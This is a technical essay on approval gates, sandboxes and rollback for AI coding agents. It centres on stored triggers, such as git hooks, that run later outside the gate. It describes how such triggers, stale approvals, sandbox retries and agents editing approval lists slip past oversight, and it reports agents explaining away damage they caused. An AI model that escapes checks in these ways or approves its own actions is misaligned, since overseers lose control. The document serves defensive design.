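Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 20 of them are dangerous. The 20 is an assumption, and the rates are Anthropic's from March.

| | Dangerous actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 20 × 0.83 = 16.6 | 9,980 × 0.004 = 39.9 |
| Allowed | 20 × 0.17 = 3.4 | 9,980 × 0.996 = 9,940.1 |

The gate blocks between 56 and 57 actions, and about 70% of those blocks are mistakes. It blocks under half a percent of harmless actions, but harmless actions are so common that these mistakes outnumber the dangerous actions. If only 2 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, the classifier would stop fewer than 2 of them and still block about 40 harmless ones.

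Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking, and the second reasons about whatever the first has flagged. The filter alone has a false-block rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%, which would mean about 848 false blocks and 1.3 misses in the example. Adding the second stage avoids about 808 of those false blocks but lets through about 2 more dangerous actions.

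For stored actions, the bottom left cell is less reassuring than it looks, because an overall miss rate can hide a much worse rate for one kind of action. If 5 of the 20 dangerous actions were arming actions and the classifier missed half of those, the total would rise only from 3.4 misses to about 5, which a builder watching the average might not notice. A wrongly approved hook can also do more harm than a wrongly approved deletion, because the hook runs at every commit until somebody removes it, while the deletion happens once.

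### Approval fatigue

Asking a person is the cautious choice for a single important question, but repeated prompts over a working day can weaken the gate. People who are tired of prompts approve them without reading, then change their settings to turn them off.

The settings are the more lasting problem. According to Anthropic's August article, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule to allow shell commands by June 2026. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any script in some programming language, which is nearly equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. That mode doesn't check writes to protected paths, so the long list of protected files had no effect in those sessions. Some of them presumably ran in disposable containers, as Anthropic recommends, but the article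 also says the share of users who write rules allowing shell commands was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Trębacz and colleagues found the same habits at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command that begins with the word "python". In a snapshot of 10,000 actions at the company, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of those 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue in 4 of the 7 denied cases and stopped to ask a person in the other 3.

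Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because rejecting a plan is also how users ask for changes to it. Still, the gap suggests that users are more likely to pay attention to a hook when it is a line in a plan ("add a check that runs before every commit") than when it is one of many file edits they are asked to approve.

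### Incomplete lists and edits that look routine

A list of protected paths covers only the paths someone thought to include. In autumn 2026, Anthropic added several entries to the list in its documentation, including the directories a user loads add-ons from, because Claude Code reloads and runs an add-on's code when a file there changes. The November version of the documentation also covers settings files that are pointers to another file. A write that reaches a protected path through such a pointer goes to the user instead of the classifier.

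Anthropic writes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete" about a related list, the broad allow rules that auto mode suspends. Rules that match the text of a command are also incomplete. Anthropic says they cover the form of a command that Claude usually writes and are not a security boundary. It recommends the sandbox for limits that have to hold however a command is worded.

GitHub Copilot had a gap of this kind in 2025. The agent could change a project's editor settings file, which let an attacker run code on the developer's machine, according to Cyber Security News' *GitHub Copilot RCE Vulnerability*. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) covers the flaw, CVE-2025-53773. An update fixed it, and Rapid7's *Microsoft Visual Studio* (2025) directs users to the latest release of Visual Studio 2022. An editor settings file usually holds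 preferences such as tab size, so a change to it is easy to treat as an ordinary edit.

Even when the list is complete and the edit reaches an approver, the edit may look too small to worry about. After stating the limits, Yang and colleagues looked at how Codex's reviewer rated the 84 out-of-scope actions. It rated authorization as low for 76, so it correctly identified most of them as actions the user hadn't permitted. Among those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 approvals, its reasons mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small.

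Anyone can delete a formatter hook, which affects one repository and may be four lines long. These facts describe the file, not what it will do when it runs. They are sound reasons to worry less about an immediate effect, because the damage stops when the action does, but deleting a hook won't take back a password it has already committed. A builder who uses risk ratings should have the approver rate the deferred effect separately, and should make sure that a low risk rating can't override a low authorization rating.

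OpenAI has also added monitoring of whole sequences of actions for a long-running model it uses internally, because steps that each look acceptable can together produce something that nobody would approve (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, July 2026).

### Different answers for different triggers

The evidence doesn't support treating every stored trigger the same way. The case for refusing a write, or at least requiring a person to approve it, is strongest for settings that control the approval gate, because one wrong approval there weakens every later check. The same goes for tool-server configuration, which can start new programs.

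It makes sense to ask a person before an agent edits personal startup files or Git settings that apply to every project. Agents seldom have a reason to change these, so the prompts should be rare enough that people will read them. In an unattended run, the gate should refuse these edits and save the proposed text for someone to install later.

Hooks, editor tasks and package settings within a single project come up more often. A classifier can review these first if it receives the file's contents, the trigger, the account that will run it, and any standing instruction about what the agent may set up. It can allow a hook that the user asked for and pass the others on for further review. Most source files, and probably memory, can be written without a check.

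The wording of the question matters, whoever answers it. "Allow an edit to `.git/hooks/pre-commit`?" describes only the immediate effect and is easy to approve without much thought. A clearer question would describe what the user is agreeing to: "Run this script before every commit in this project, with your access to files and the network?"

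## Tying the approval to what runs, and checking again when it runs

A developer who approves a pre-commit hook has a particular script in mind. Git keeps no record of that approval, so it will run the hook even if someone has rewritten the script since.

### Checks that go out of date

A time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw occurs when a program checks something about an object, then acts on the result after it has stopped being true. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, studied such flaws in Unix, where some programs run with full control of the machine on behalf of ordinary users. Such a program may check that the user is allowed to write to a file, then open the file by name. If the name refers to a different file by then, the program opens a file whose permissions it never checked.

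Bishop and Dilger identify two conditions for an exploitable flaw. The programming condition is that two steps are separated by an interval and the second relies on the first. The environmental condition is that, during that interval, someone untrusted can change what the first step established. A stored action always meets the programming condition, because people store a script so that it can run later. The builder of an approval gate therefore has to control who can make changes during the interval, or check again at the end of it.

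An object can change in two ways. Its name can come to refer to something else, or its contents can change. Unix looks up a path name afresh each time, one directory after another, so a change to any part of the path can lead to a different file. Bishop and Dilger prove this for a path through directories d₁ to dₙ to a file f:

```
w(d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f)  =  w(d₁) ∨ w(d₂) ∨ … ∨ w(dₙ) ∨ w(f)
```

Here w is true if an untrusted user can change what a name refers to during the interval, and ∨ means "or". One changeable directory makes the whole path unreliable. A Git setting determines which hooks directory Git uses, so an approval of the formatter hook should cover that setting as well as the hook's path.

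A program can avoid the lookup by keeping a file descriptor, the handle it gets when it opens a file, which refers directly to the file object. The program then keeps using the same file even if the name is later pointed at a different one. However, the file's contents can still change, and for a script the contents matter most.

MITRE's *CWE-367*, the entry for TOCTOU in a public list of software and hardware weaknesses, recommends locking a resource before checking it, so that it can't change before the program uses it. It also suggests rechecking the resource after use. Where neither locking nor a single indivisible operation is possible, a programmer can shorten the time between check and use, which makes an attack harder but doesn't remove the flaw. One of the entry's real examples is similar to an approved hook. Someone could replace a browser add-on after the software had verified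 it but before it ran.

Both works are mainly about attackers, but an ordinary update to the formatter or its configuration can also make an approval out of date.

### An unchanged file that nobody agreed to run

Even if the hook and everything it calls stay byte-for-byte identical after approval, the commit can still do something nobody approved if the approval covered only creating the file. The approver agreed to the write without considering what the script would do later. This isn't a TOCTOU flaw in the strict sense, because everything the approver checked is still true. In Wang's experiment, the agent likewise issued the approved command unaltered, and the hook still added the scratch file.

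Freezing a hook's content only protects against the file being changed after approval. A gate could make the hook read-only, or let it run only if it matches the approved version, but if nobody agreed to what the hook does at commit, it will still have the same unapproved effect every time. Asking a better approval question can fix that, but it doesn't protect against later changes. A developer can knowingly agree to run a script at every commit and, a month later, be running a different script.

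The principle of complete mediation, which Saltzer and Schroeder give in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), covers both problems. It requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. This applies during normal operation and also during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when many stored items run. Saltzer and Schroeder also advise scepticism towards any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If someone's authority changes, the system has to update the remembered results.

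An approval given when the agent writes the hook is a remembered result of this kind, and Git doesn't consult it when running the hook. Complete mediation also requires a reliable way to identify the source of every request. A hook runs under the developer's account, so a check based only on the account would attribute all of the hook's requests to the developer.

Saltzer and Schroeder present their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Asking a person about every hook at every commit would be too burdensome, but a program can check the hooks and ask the person only when something differs from what they approved.

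The same weakness comes up often in newer work on agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers and traces many of the problems they address to four root causes, one of which is that "authorization is checked once and trusted forever". Rashidi finds this in permissions that outlast the subtask they were for, in tool descriptions that a client checks only when it first discovers the tool, and in add-ons that need only one approval. Rashidi also notes that the papers on TOCTOU and the papers on MCP tools don't cite each other, although rechecking immediately before use might help with both problems.

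### Closing a gap of seconds

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested defences against TOCTOU flaws in agents. They took 66 tasks that each need at least two tool calls from AgentDojo, a set of tests in which agents handle banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. They labelled 56 of the tasks by hand as potentially vulnerable because an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes that it hasn't changed.

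They tried three defences, each at a different stage of the agent's work.

- Prompt rewriting changes the user's request to discourage plans that check something first and act on it later. It cut the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- State integrity monitoring uses a list of risky pairs of tools, which a language model (GPT-4o) drew up from the tools' descriptions. If the agent is about to complete a risky pair, the monitor stops the call and alerts the user. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans.
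- Tool fusing combines two calls into one operation, so that the agent doesn't stop to think between them. In the Slack tasks, it cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three defences, the share of executed trajectories (the sequences of actions the agent took) containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight to about five, which could easily be chance. The 95% reduction in the gap between calls is a much clearer result, but MITRE says this type of improvement doesn't fix the problem. Lilienthal and Hong attribute the weak detection to the monitor's reliance on tool descriptions, since their own labelling also considered the user's request and the agent's plan.

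None of this helps much with the formatter hook, because a monitor of the agent's tool calls would detect the agent writing the hook but not the developer's commit that runs it hours or months later.

### An approval for one execution

EffectMatch, the database defence that cancels an invoice update if it also produces an unapproved notification, handles changed circumstances more thoroughly. Its rules, which Zhang and colleagues call the Effect Commit Contract, tie an approval to one execution and to the state at the time of approval.

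1. The application specifies the changes it will accept before anything runs, for example that invoice 4711 goes from pending to paid and nothing else changes.
2. The system signs this approval and ties it to its source, the current state of the task, the version of the plan, an expiry time and one particular execution. If the vendor goes onto a blocklist after the approval, the state no longer matches and the approval is invalid.
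3. Before the first step that could have an effect, the system marks the approval as used. A retry, a second worker or a copy of the request then finds it already spent. It stays spent even if the program crashes.
4. The system runs the operation in an unfinished transaction and compares the changes with the approved ones.
5. If they match, it issues a permit for that exact result. It rechecks the state, the permissions and the configuration just before saving.
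6. It records the outcome, and later tasks have to read that record before they continue.

The agent can't write the list of acceptable changes or report what happened. Zhang and colleagues point out that the check would otherwise amount to the agent vouching for itself.

They removed the parts one at a time to find out which were necessary. Every test in this table contains the fault that the removed part is meant to catch.

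| Part removed | Fault in the test | With the part | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the approved changes | A missing, extra or altered change | 144 rejected | 144 wrong results saved |
| Tie to one execution and starting state | An approval meant for another execution | 45 rejected | 45 saved |
| Single use | A second use of the same approval | 20 rejected | 20 duplicate effects |
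| Check of the approval's source | An approval from an untrusted source | 20 rejected | 20 accepted |
| Permit for the exact result | A different result after the check | 20 rejected | 20 wrong results saved |
| Fresh check of the environment before saving | A database permission granted after the first check | 20 rejected | 20 saved |

The pattern is clean because the researchers built each fault to match a part of the system. The result shows that no part makes another redundant, but it doesn't show how often such faults occur in practice.

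For the 15 tasks that produced the 144 faults in the first row, the researchers worked out the right outcome from the request before running anything. EffectMatch also saved all 45 correct executions of those tasks. By contrast, a workflow that cancels whenever a tool reports an error caught none of the 117 faults in the business tasks, because the tools reported success. The larger test on 206 tasks is less demanding than it sounds, because the approved outcome came from an earlier correct run of the same task. Someone using the system on new work has to specify the right outcome in advance, which may be the hardest part.

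The checks take little time compared with a model acting as approver, which takes seconds. On 18 business tasks, EffectMatch added a median of about 1 millisecond, and checking a live database's permissions and configuration added about 15 milliseconds. But caution can also delay work. In 90 runs that stopped after saving a correct result but before recording the decision, all later work stayed blocked until someone sorted out what had happened.

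Zhang and colleagues treat a later step as part of the approved execution only if someone registered it as a continuation and it presents matching identifiers and a matching line of authority. Any other later step needs a new approval. In 20 trials of this rule, the system allowed 5 continuations and refused 15, as the researchers intended.

Under that rule, approval to write the hook in the morning would not cover a commit in the afternoon. The contract is hard to apply to hooks, though, because nobody can list the exact changes in a commit that the developer hasn't prepared yet. The approver could instead agree to a rule, such as "reformat the files the developer has staged and change nothing else". A program could then work out the permitted changes at each commit and compare them with what the hook did, which would have caught the scratch file.

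### What to record with an approval

A content hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character gives a different hash, and with a modern hash function nobody can feasibly produce a second file with the same hash. A gate can store the hash of the approved text and later compare it with the file's current hash, without keeping a copy of the script or analyzing it.

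A hash shows only whether the things it covers have changed. If it covers the hook's four lines but not the formatter's configuration, the hook can start behaving differently while the hash still matches. A hash of every file in the project would change at every commit, and the developer would have to approve the hook again each time. For the formatter hook, it is probably enough to include the script, the configuration, the formatter's version and Git's hooks setting, because these change rarely and any change to them is worth checking. A hash of local files can't cover a plugin that the formatter downloads when it runs.

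An approval record needs other conditions besides the hash.

| Part of the record | For the formatter hook | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | The script and the files and settings it depends on | Someone changes what will run |
| Preconditions | The repository is still private | The surroundings change while the files stay the same |
| Expiry | 15 minutes for the write, perhaps 30 days for the runs | A forgotten approval stays valid indefinitely |
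| Single use | One write to the hooks directory | The agent uses an old approval for a new edit |
| Deferred effect | The script runs at every commit, as whoever commits | The approver agrees only to the creation of a file |

Writing a hook and running it need separate limits. Approval to write it can be single-use, because the agent needs to create the hook only once, but a hook meant to run at every commit needs approval that covers repeated runs.

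### The formatter hook at 16:00

Suppose a gate has a content hash, an expiry time and a single-use limit, but applies them only to the agent's tool calls.

| Time | Event | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The developer approves one write of this exact hook | Records the hash and an expiry time of 10:15 |
| 10:02 | The agent writes the hook | Confirms the hash and the time, then marks the approval as used |
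| 10:15 | The approval expires | Would refuse any further write under it |
| 14:00 | The developer downloads a colleague's changes, including a new formatter configuration | Nothing |
| 16:00 | The developer commits from an ordinary terminal, and Git runs the hook | Nothing |

Every part of the gate works as designed. The expiry time limits how long the agent has to write the hook, but not how long the hook can go on running. At 16:00 the approval has been invalid for nearly six hours, but the hook still runs because Git runs hooks without going through the gate. A shorter expiry or a stronger hash wouldn't prevent this.

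To check a hook each time it runs, the gate could install a small launcher in Git's hooks directory and store the agent's script elsewhere. At each commit, Git starts the launcher, which compares the script and its dependencies with the approval record and runs the script only if they match. At the developer's 16:00 commit, the launcher would detect the new formatter configuration and could ask about it.

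The launcher must not introduce a TOCTOU flaw of its own. If it checked the script and then opened it again by name, the file could change between the two steps. It should read the script once, calculate the hash from what it read, and run that same copy. The launcher, the approval record and the hooks setting must also be stored at protected paths, or the agent could change them by mistake along with other files.

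The right response to a failed check depends on the hook. Skipping a formatter with a warning does little harm and still lets the developer commit, but stopping the commit is safer if the hook scans for passwords. This design also works for other programs that start a separate file, but it is harder to apply to a shell startup file, which the shell reads directly.

### Tools that ask before running stored code

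Some developer tools already have a check at the point of use. They differ mainly in what the approval covers.

Direnv, which loads per-directory environment files, is the strictest of the four compared here. Before each shell prompt, it looks for a file called `.envrc` in the current folder and the folders above it, and it blocks a new file until the user allows it. Without this step, according to direnv's *unclutter your .profile*, any downloaded repository could wipe a user's hard drive as soon as they entered its folder. Direnv asks again when the file changes, according to a guide from DeployHQ, a company that makes deployment software. If users edit the file through direnv's own shortcut, direnv reloads it without asking for separate approval.

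The check has documented limits. An approved file can load another `.envrc` from a folder above it, and direnv does not check that second file, though it can compare a script downloaded from the web with a hash that the user supplies. Users can also list trusted locations in a settings file, and direnv loads the files there whatever they contain. A gate that relies on direnv should therefore protect those settings and show the approver any files that the `.envrc` loads.

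The editor VS Code has a feature called Workspace Trust that opens an unfamiliar folder in a restricted mode, which disables tasks, debugging and many extensions until the user marks the folder as trusted. That decision remains in force when the folder's contents change. Users can also trust a parent folder and everything below it. Workspace Trust is useful for a project that someone has just downloaded, but it gives little protection from a coding agent, because the agent normally works in a folder that the user already trusts. If the agent adds an editor task there, Workspace Trust doesn't prompt the user again.

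The package manager pnpm asks the user to approve packages before it runs their install scripts, and it stores the approved names in the project's settings. An approval by name also covers later versions, whose scripts may differ. Newer releases of pnpm let users approve exact versions instead. Approving an exact version is close to approving its content, because a published version normally stays the same and pnpm's lockfile records a hash of it. But the script may still download something else when it runs.

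Codex requires the user to review the definition of a harness hook, a handler that runs at a fixed point in the agent's own cycle, before the hook runs for the first time. The definition includes the event and the command. Codex stores a hash of the definition, and if the definition changes, it skips the hook until the user reviews it again. But if the command starts a script in a separate file, editing that file doesn't change the definition or its hash.

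| Tool | What the approval covers | What reopens the question | Cost to the user | Does it ask again after an agent's edit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| direnv | The content of one `.envrc` file | Any change to the file | One command after each change | Yes, unless the folder is exempt or the edit is to another file that it loads |
| VS Code | A folder | Opening a folder the user hasn't trusted | One answer per folder or parent folder | No, in a trusted folder |
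| pnpm | A package name, or a name and version | A new package with install scripts, or a new version if the approval names one | One decision per package or version | Only if the edit brings in something not yet approved |
| Codex | The definition of a harness hook | A new or changed definition | One review per definition | Yes for the definition, no for a separate script |

The names in the pnpm settings and the trusted folders in the direnv settings are approvals stored as text. An agent that can edit them, or run a command that records the user's consent, can approve its own work. It may do so unintentionally while trying to get an installation to succeed. Because an agent shouldn't vouch for itself, a gate should treat these edits and commands as arming actions and leave them to a person.

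In versions of the AI code editor Cursor up to 1.2.4, a user's approval of an MCP server stayed valid after someone changed the command in its configuration, so the new command could run without new approval (CVE-2025-54136). Version 1.3 fixed this by asking for approval again when the configuration changes.

A harness also has to ask the user whether they trust a project's code before running it. Rashidi describes two flaws in Claude Code that let a project act before the user had answered. Versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user accepted the trust dialog (CVE-2025-59536). Before version 2.0.65, a malicious project could send out data, including the user's Anthropic access keys, before the user confirmed that they trusted the project (CVE-2026-21852). Anthropic has fixed both. A builder should check that the harness doesn't load any of a project's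 settings until the user has answered.

Even a well-timed prompt may not give the user enough information to decide. When direnv blocks a file, it tells the user to approve the content, and VS Code asks whether the user trusts the files' authors. Neither message explains what will happen if the user agrees, so the user has to open the file to find out. The prompt also appears when the user is trying to do something else, such as enter a folder or install a package, and agreeing is the quickest way to continue. A launcher for git hooks could give the developer something specific to decide by showing what has changed since the last approval, for example that the formatter's configuration now includes a plugin that uses the network.

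## Limiting and removing what is left behind

Every gate misses some harmful actions, and a git hook that gets past one stays in place until somebody removes it. A builder can reduce the damage without improving the gate, by limiting what a stored item can reach and how long it lasts. Roughly, for each harmful item that an agent tries to store:

```
expected harm  =  m × n × d
```

Here m is the miss rate, n is the number of times the item runs before someone removes it, and d is the average harm per run. Better approval lowers only m, while confinement lowers d and deletion lowers n. A developer who commits ten times a day on 250 working days runs a hook 2,500 times a year. If the hook sits in a container that the developer deletes that evening, it runs about ten times and can access only what the container can. A single run can do nearly all the harm, for instance by publishing a password,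 so deleting the hook quickly doesn't remove the need to limit its access.

### Operating-system sandboxes

Claude Code's sandbox limits the agent's shell commands and every process they start, even if a command does more than its name suggests. According to Anthropic, the sandbox is off by default. Once it is on, a command can write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. It can read almost every file on the computer, including credential files, unless the user restricts read access. Its network traffic must go through a proxy that checks each destination.

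These limits stop a shell command from changing a startup file in the user's home directory or installing a scheduled job or service, because those are normally stored outside the project. Inside the project, the sandbox also blocks writes to Git's hooks and settings, shell startup files, editor settings, and the files Claude Code loads its own settings and tool servers from. Users can't exempt one of these paths without turning off file isolation altogether. This list is shorter than the approval gate's list of protected paths, so a builder should add the missing triggers from the inventory as extra write restrictions. The rest of Git's directory stays writable, so an agent can make an ordinary commit without leaving the sandbox, unlike in Codex.

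File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent under an attacker's control could send out login keys if only its file access were limited, or escape the sandbox and gain network access if only its network access were limited. Stored triggers are one way to escape. Without file isolation, a sandboxed command can change a startup or settings file that later commands read, giving itself wider access on the next run.

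The sandbox also doesn't cover Claude Code's editing tools, MCP servers or harness hooks. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, and a rule that allows the command also allows the retry without a prompt. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. Administrators can turn off the retry and make Claude Code exit if the sandbox is unavailable, and anyone who relies on the sandbox should do both.

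### How a file crosses the boundary

Suppose a builder makes a simple sandbox that lets the agent change anything in the project but nothing outside it. The agent writes the formatter hook and makes a commit, and the developer makes another commit that evening.

| Event | Where the program runs | Files it can change | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the hook | Inside the sandbox | The project | None |
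| The agent commits, and Git runs the hook | Inside the sandbox | The project | None |
| The developer commits, and Git runs the hook | An ordinary terminal | Everything the developer can change | Full access |

The sandbox works correctly throughout. It limits processes, and a file keeps no record of the limits on the process that wrote it.

Claude Code and Codex refuse writes to Git's hooks directory, which solves the problem for this hook but not for other files that someone will run later. Suppose the developer already has a formatter hook and asks the agent to add a formatting rule. The sandbox has to allow the edit to the formatter's configuration, and that edit changes what the hook does at the next commit, when it runs with the developer's access.

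OpenAI's *Permissions* advises users to treat writes to scripts, build steps, package-manager hooks, startup files and shared directories as sensitive, because other tools or people may run those files outside the sandbox. The advice is sound but hard to follow, since scripts and build steps make up much of what a coding agent writes. Codex lets users make chosen folders read-only within a writable project. This works for editor settings, which an agent rarely needs to change, but not for source code.

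Exemptions can cause the same problem without any action by the developer. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so users may exempt it. Anthropic warns that an exempt tool runs with the user's full access, and that if the tool acts on a project file, the agent can edit that file before the tool runs. Exempting one command is therefore safer than exempting the whole tool.

### NVIDIA's stricter rule

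In January 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, published *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which treats three controls as mandatory for confining coding agents. The sandbox should block network connections except to known destinations, block writes outside the workspace, and block writes to the agent's configuration files wherever they are.

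NVIDIA's rule on configuration files is stricter than Anthropic's. In Claude Code, a user or a classifier can usually approve a write to a protected path. Under NVIDIA's rule, the harness offers no way to approve such a write, so the user has to edit the file by hand. The rule is stricter because harness hooks and local MCP servers often run outside the sandbox.

For other actions that break the sandbox's limits, NVIDIA calls for a fresh approval every time and states that "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control". In its example, if the harness saves the approval of one legitimate edit to a shell startup file, a later malicious edit can go through without a prompt.

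NVIDIA also recommends putting the whole code editor in the sandbox, along with everything it starts. A hook that runs when the developer commits from the editor then has the same limits as the agent, but a commit from a separate terminal still runs the hook outside the sandbox.

NVIDIA's guidance is based on its team's experience and gives no measurements. It covers prompt injection and treats inaccurate output as the user's responsibility, though blocking a write stops an overeager agent just as well as a hijacked one. It mostly discusses harness hooks, so a builder who follows it should add Git's hooks directory to the blocked files. NVIDIA lists hooks and MCP startup commands that arrive with a downloaded project as a risk that remains even with all three mandatory controls, because the agent never writes them.

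NVIDIA recommends letting an agent write only to places that hold nothing executable. An agent that drafts reports could work within that limit, but a coding agent couldn't.

### Containers and cloud sessions

Deleting a container removes every startup file, scheduled job, service and extension that the agent left in it. Unlike protecting specific paths, this also removes triggers that nobody thought to list. Which triggers survive depends on how the project's files enter and leave the container.

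If a developer has Docker mount the project, the container works directly on the folder on the developer's machine. The formatter hook then goes into the real Git directory and remains there after the container is gone. The container can instead download its own copy of the project and push finished work to a branch. Git doesn't push its hooks directory, so the hook disappears with the container. A CI workflow is pushed, however, and may run on the server while the container still exists.

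An agent's changes can also outlast a session through settings that users want to keep. OpenAI's example container for Codex keeps command history and Codex's configuration in permanent storage, so a new container starts with whatever the last session left there. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which confines all of Claude Code instead of only its shell commands, needs write access to Claude Code's configuration directory. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that a session could save to that directory harness hooks, permission rules or MCP servers that run unsandboxed at the next launch. It tells users to deny writes to the files that hold them.

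The runtime also protects Git's hooks and some other triggers automatically, but less thoroughly on Linux than on a Mac. On a Mac it checks each write as it happens, while on Linux it makes its list of denied paths at launch, so the list doesn't cover a repository that the agent downloads or creates during the session.

Some cloud services also limit what a trigger can use while the session lasts. Codex's cloud containers make secrets available during setup and remove them before the agent starts. The agent then works offline by default. Anthropic's cloud sessions keep the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and give the session credentials with a narrower scope.

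NVIDIA suggests creating a sandbox for each task or rebuilding a longer-lived one on a schedule, such as weekly. With weekly rebuilding, a harmful scheduled job could run for up to seven days, but developers wait for setup much less often than with a new sandbox for each task.

### Staging changes until someone reviews them

A staged file system lets the agent work normally but keeps its changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) present one, YoloFS, in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. They began with 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the 207 that described real harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved harm outside the project, which is why YoloFS covers the whole file system. People seldom report sessions that went well, so these figures describe the harm agents cause but can't show how often they cause it.

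A session under YoloFS has four steps.

1. The agent's commands run in a view of the file system that looks like the real one. When a command changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and leaves the original alone.
2. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong.
3. If a command tries to use a path that the user has marked as "ask", YoloFS pauses it and asks the user about that path. By default this includes the home directory.
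4. At the end, the user reviews all the changes together and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

For a stored trigger, keeping the agent's changes separate matters more than being able to undo them. If the agent writes the formatter hook under YoloFS, the hooks directory is unchanged in the developer's ordinary terminal, so a commit made there in the evening doesn't run the hook. If the agent commits during the session, the hook runs against the staged files and its changes appear in the summary. Once the user accepts the hook, it becomes an ordinary file that YoloFS no longer controls.

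The final review is therefore a separate approval gate. The reviewer sees everything the agent changed, including files that Git ignores, but a four-line hook is easy to miss among hundreds of edits. A builder could use the inventory to list triggers first. Zhong and colleagues connected YoloFS to Claude Code by routing the agent's shell commands through it, so a builder should also check that the harness's editing tools go through YoloFS.

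A test of YoloFS examined whether an agent would notice damage and undo it. In 11 tasks, a routine command such as running a formatter also deleted or overwrote files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11. With YoloFS, it undid the damage in 8 without being told to look for it. In the other 3, it saw the changes and accepted them. In one of these, a deployment script deleted the source folder after copying it, and Claude took this to be normal for a deployment. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them.

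On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, with nearly the same success rate (99% and 98%). It needed fewer responses mainly because it lets the agent work freely inside the project. All the damage in these tests was immediate, and the projects had at most 41 lines of code, so the tests don't show whether an agent would recognize a harmful hook in a large project.

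### The larger rerun

Wu and colleagues ran YoloFS on the 102 dangerous tasks they used to test Caper, their system for trial runs before approval. The agent went back to an earlier snapshot in 66 runs, three of which still ended in harm. Of the 36 runs in which it never did, 33 ended in harm. In total, 36 of the 102 runs (35.3%) ended in harm.

In Zhong and colleagues' test, the agent left the damage in place in 3 of 11 tasks. Wu and colleagues tested a different model, and about a third of its runs ended with damage. Both results suggest that an agent that sees the effects of its commands will undo most of the obvious damage but explain away some of it. Wu and colleagues conclude that someone other than the agent should decide whether to allow the changes before they take effect. Caper works this way, and far fewer of the same tasks ended in harm with it.

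The comparison is a little unfair to YoloFS, which relies on a person to make the final decision. A careful reviewer would probably notice the damaged file in the list of changes. The 35.3% figure is better evidence about the agent's judgement than about staging.

Undoing damage also doesn't complete the agent's task. With this approach, only 22.5% of the dangerous tasks ended with the work done and nothing harmed, compared with 60.8% under Caper, which blocks a command and tells the agent why.

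On SABER, the benchmark that includes leaks and other kinds of harm, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm with YoloFS and 19.7% with no approval at all. Wu and colleagues attribute this to credentials that can't be recalled once an agent has sent them. That explains why undo doesn't help with leaks, but not why harm would be more common with YoloFS. The difference could easily be chance, since it is about ten tasks in 682, or a result of the different setup, since YoloFS ran inside Claude Code and the unprotected agent did not.

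### What rollback can't undo

Rollback restores files on a machine that the user controls. If a hook sends a password to a server, restoring the project to its state before the commit doesn't remove the server's copy, so the only remedy is to change the password. Wu and colleagues give the same warning about changes to remote services. Zhong and colleagues extend it to reading, since an agent's reading of a secret can't be undone. A builder therefore has to block network connections and sensitive reads before they happen, but can leave ordinary file changes to be undone later.

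How much harm deleting a stored trigger prevents also depends on when it is deleted. Suppose the agent writes the formatter hook at 10:00, the developer commits and pushes at 16:00, and somebody discovers the problem at 17:00. Deleting the hook at noon would have prevented all the harm, but deleting it at 17:00 prevents only future harm, because the scratch file is already on the server. Restoring a snapshot of the whole machine from 09:59 would remove the hook, but it would also discard the developer's work since then.

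Git is a poor tool for this kind of rollback. Returning to an earlier commit restores the tracked files but leaves the hook in place because Git doesn't track it. Zhong and colleagues add that Git misses ignored files and everything outside the repository, and that it stores its history in an ordinary directory, which an agent can damage. In the reports where they could tell how recovery went, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss.

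Rolling back can also destroy evidence, because some file systems discard everything written after the snapshot they restore. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in its log, so the user can still see what the agent tried to store. A builder who uses simpler snapshots should copy the hook and the list of changes before restoring.

### Checking after the session

OpenAI advises Codex users to start with no uncommitted changes, work on a separate branch and review the diff (a line-by-line list of changes). These steps make the agent's edits to source files easy to find, but they don't cover most of the places where a trigger can be stored.

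| Where to look | Does an ordinary Git diff show it? | A better check |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked files, including CI workflows | Yes | Read the diff before merging |
| New files that nobody has added to Git | No | Ask Git for a list of untracked files |
| Ignored files, such as installed packages | No | Compare with a baseline, or delete and reinstall them |
| Git's hooks and settings | No | Compare with a baseline |
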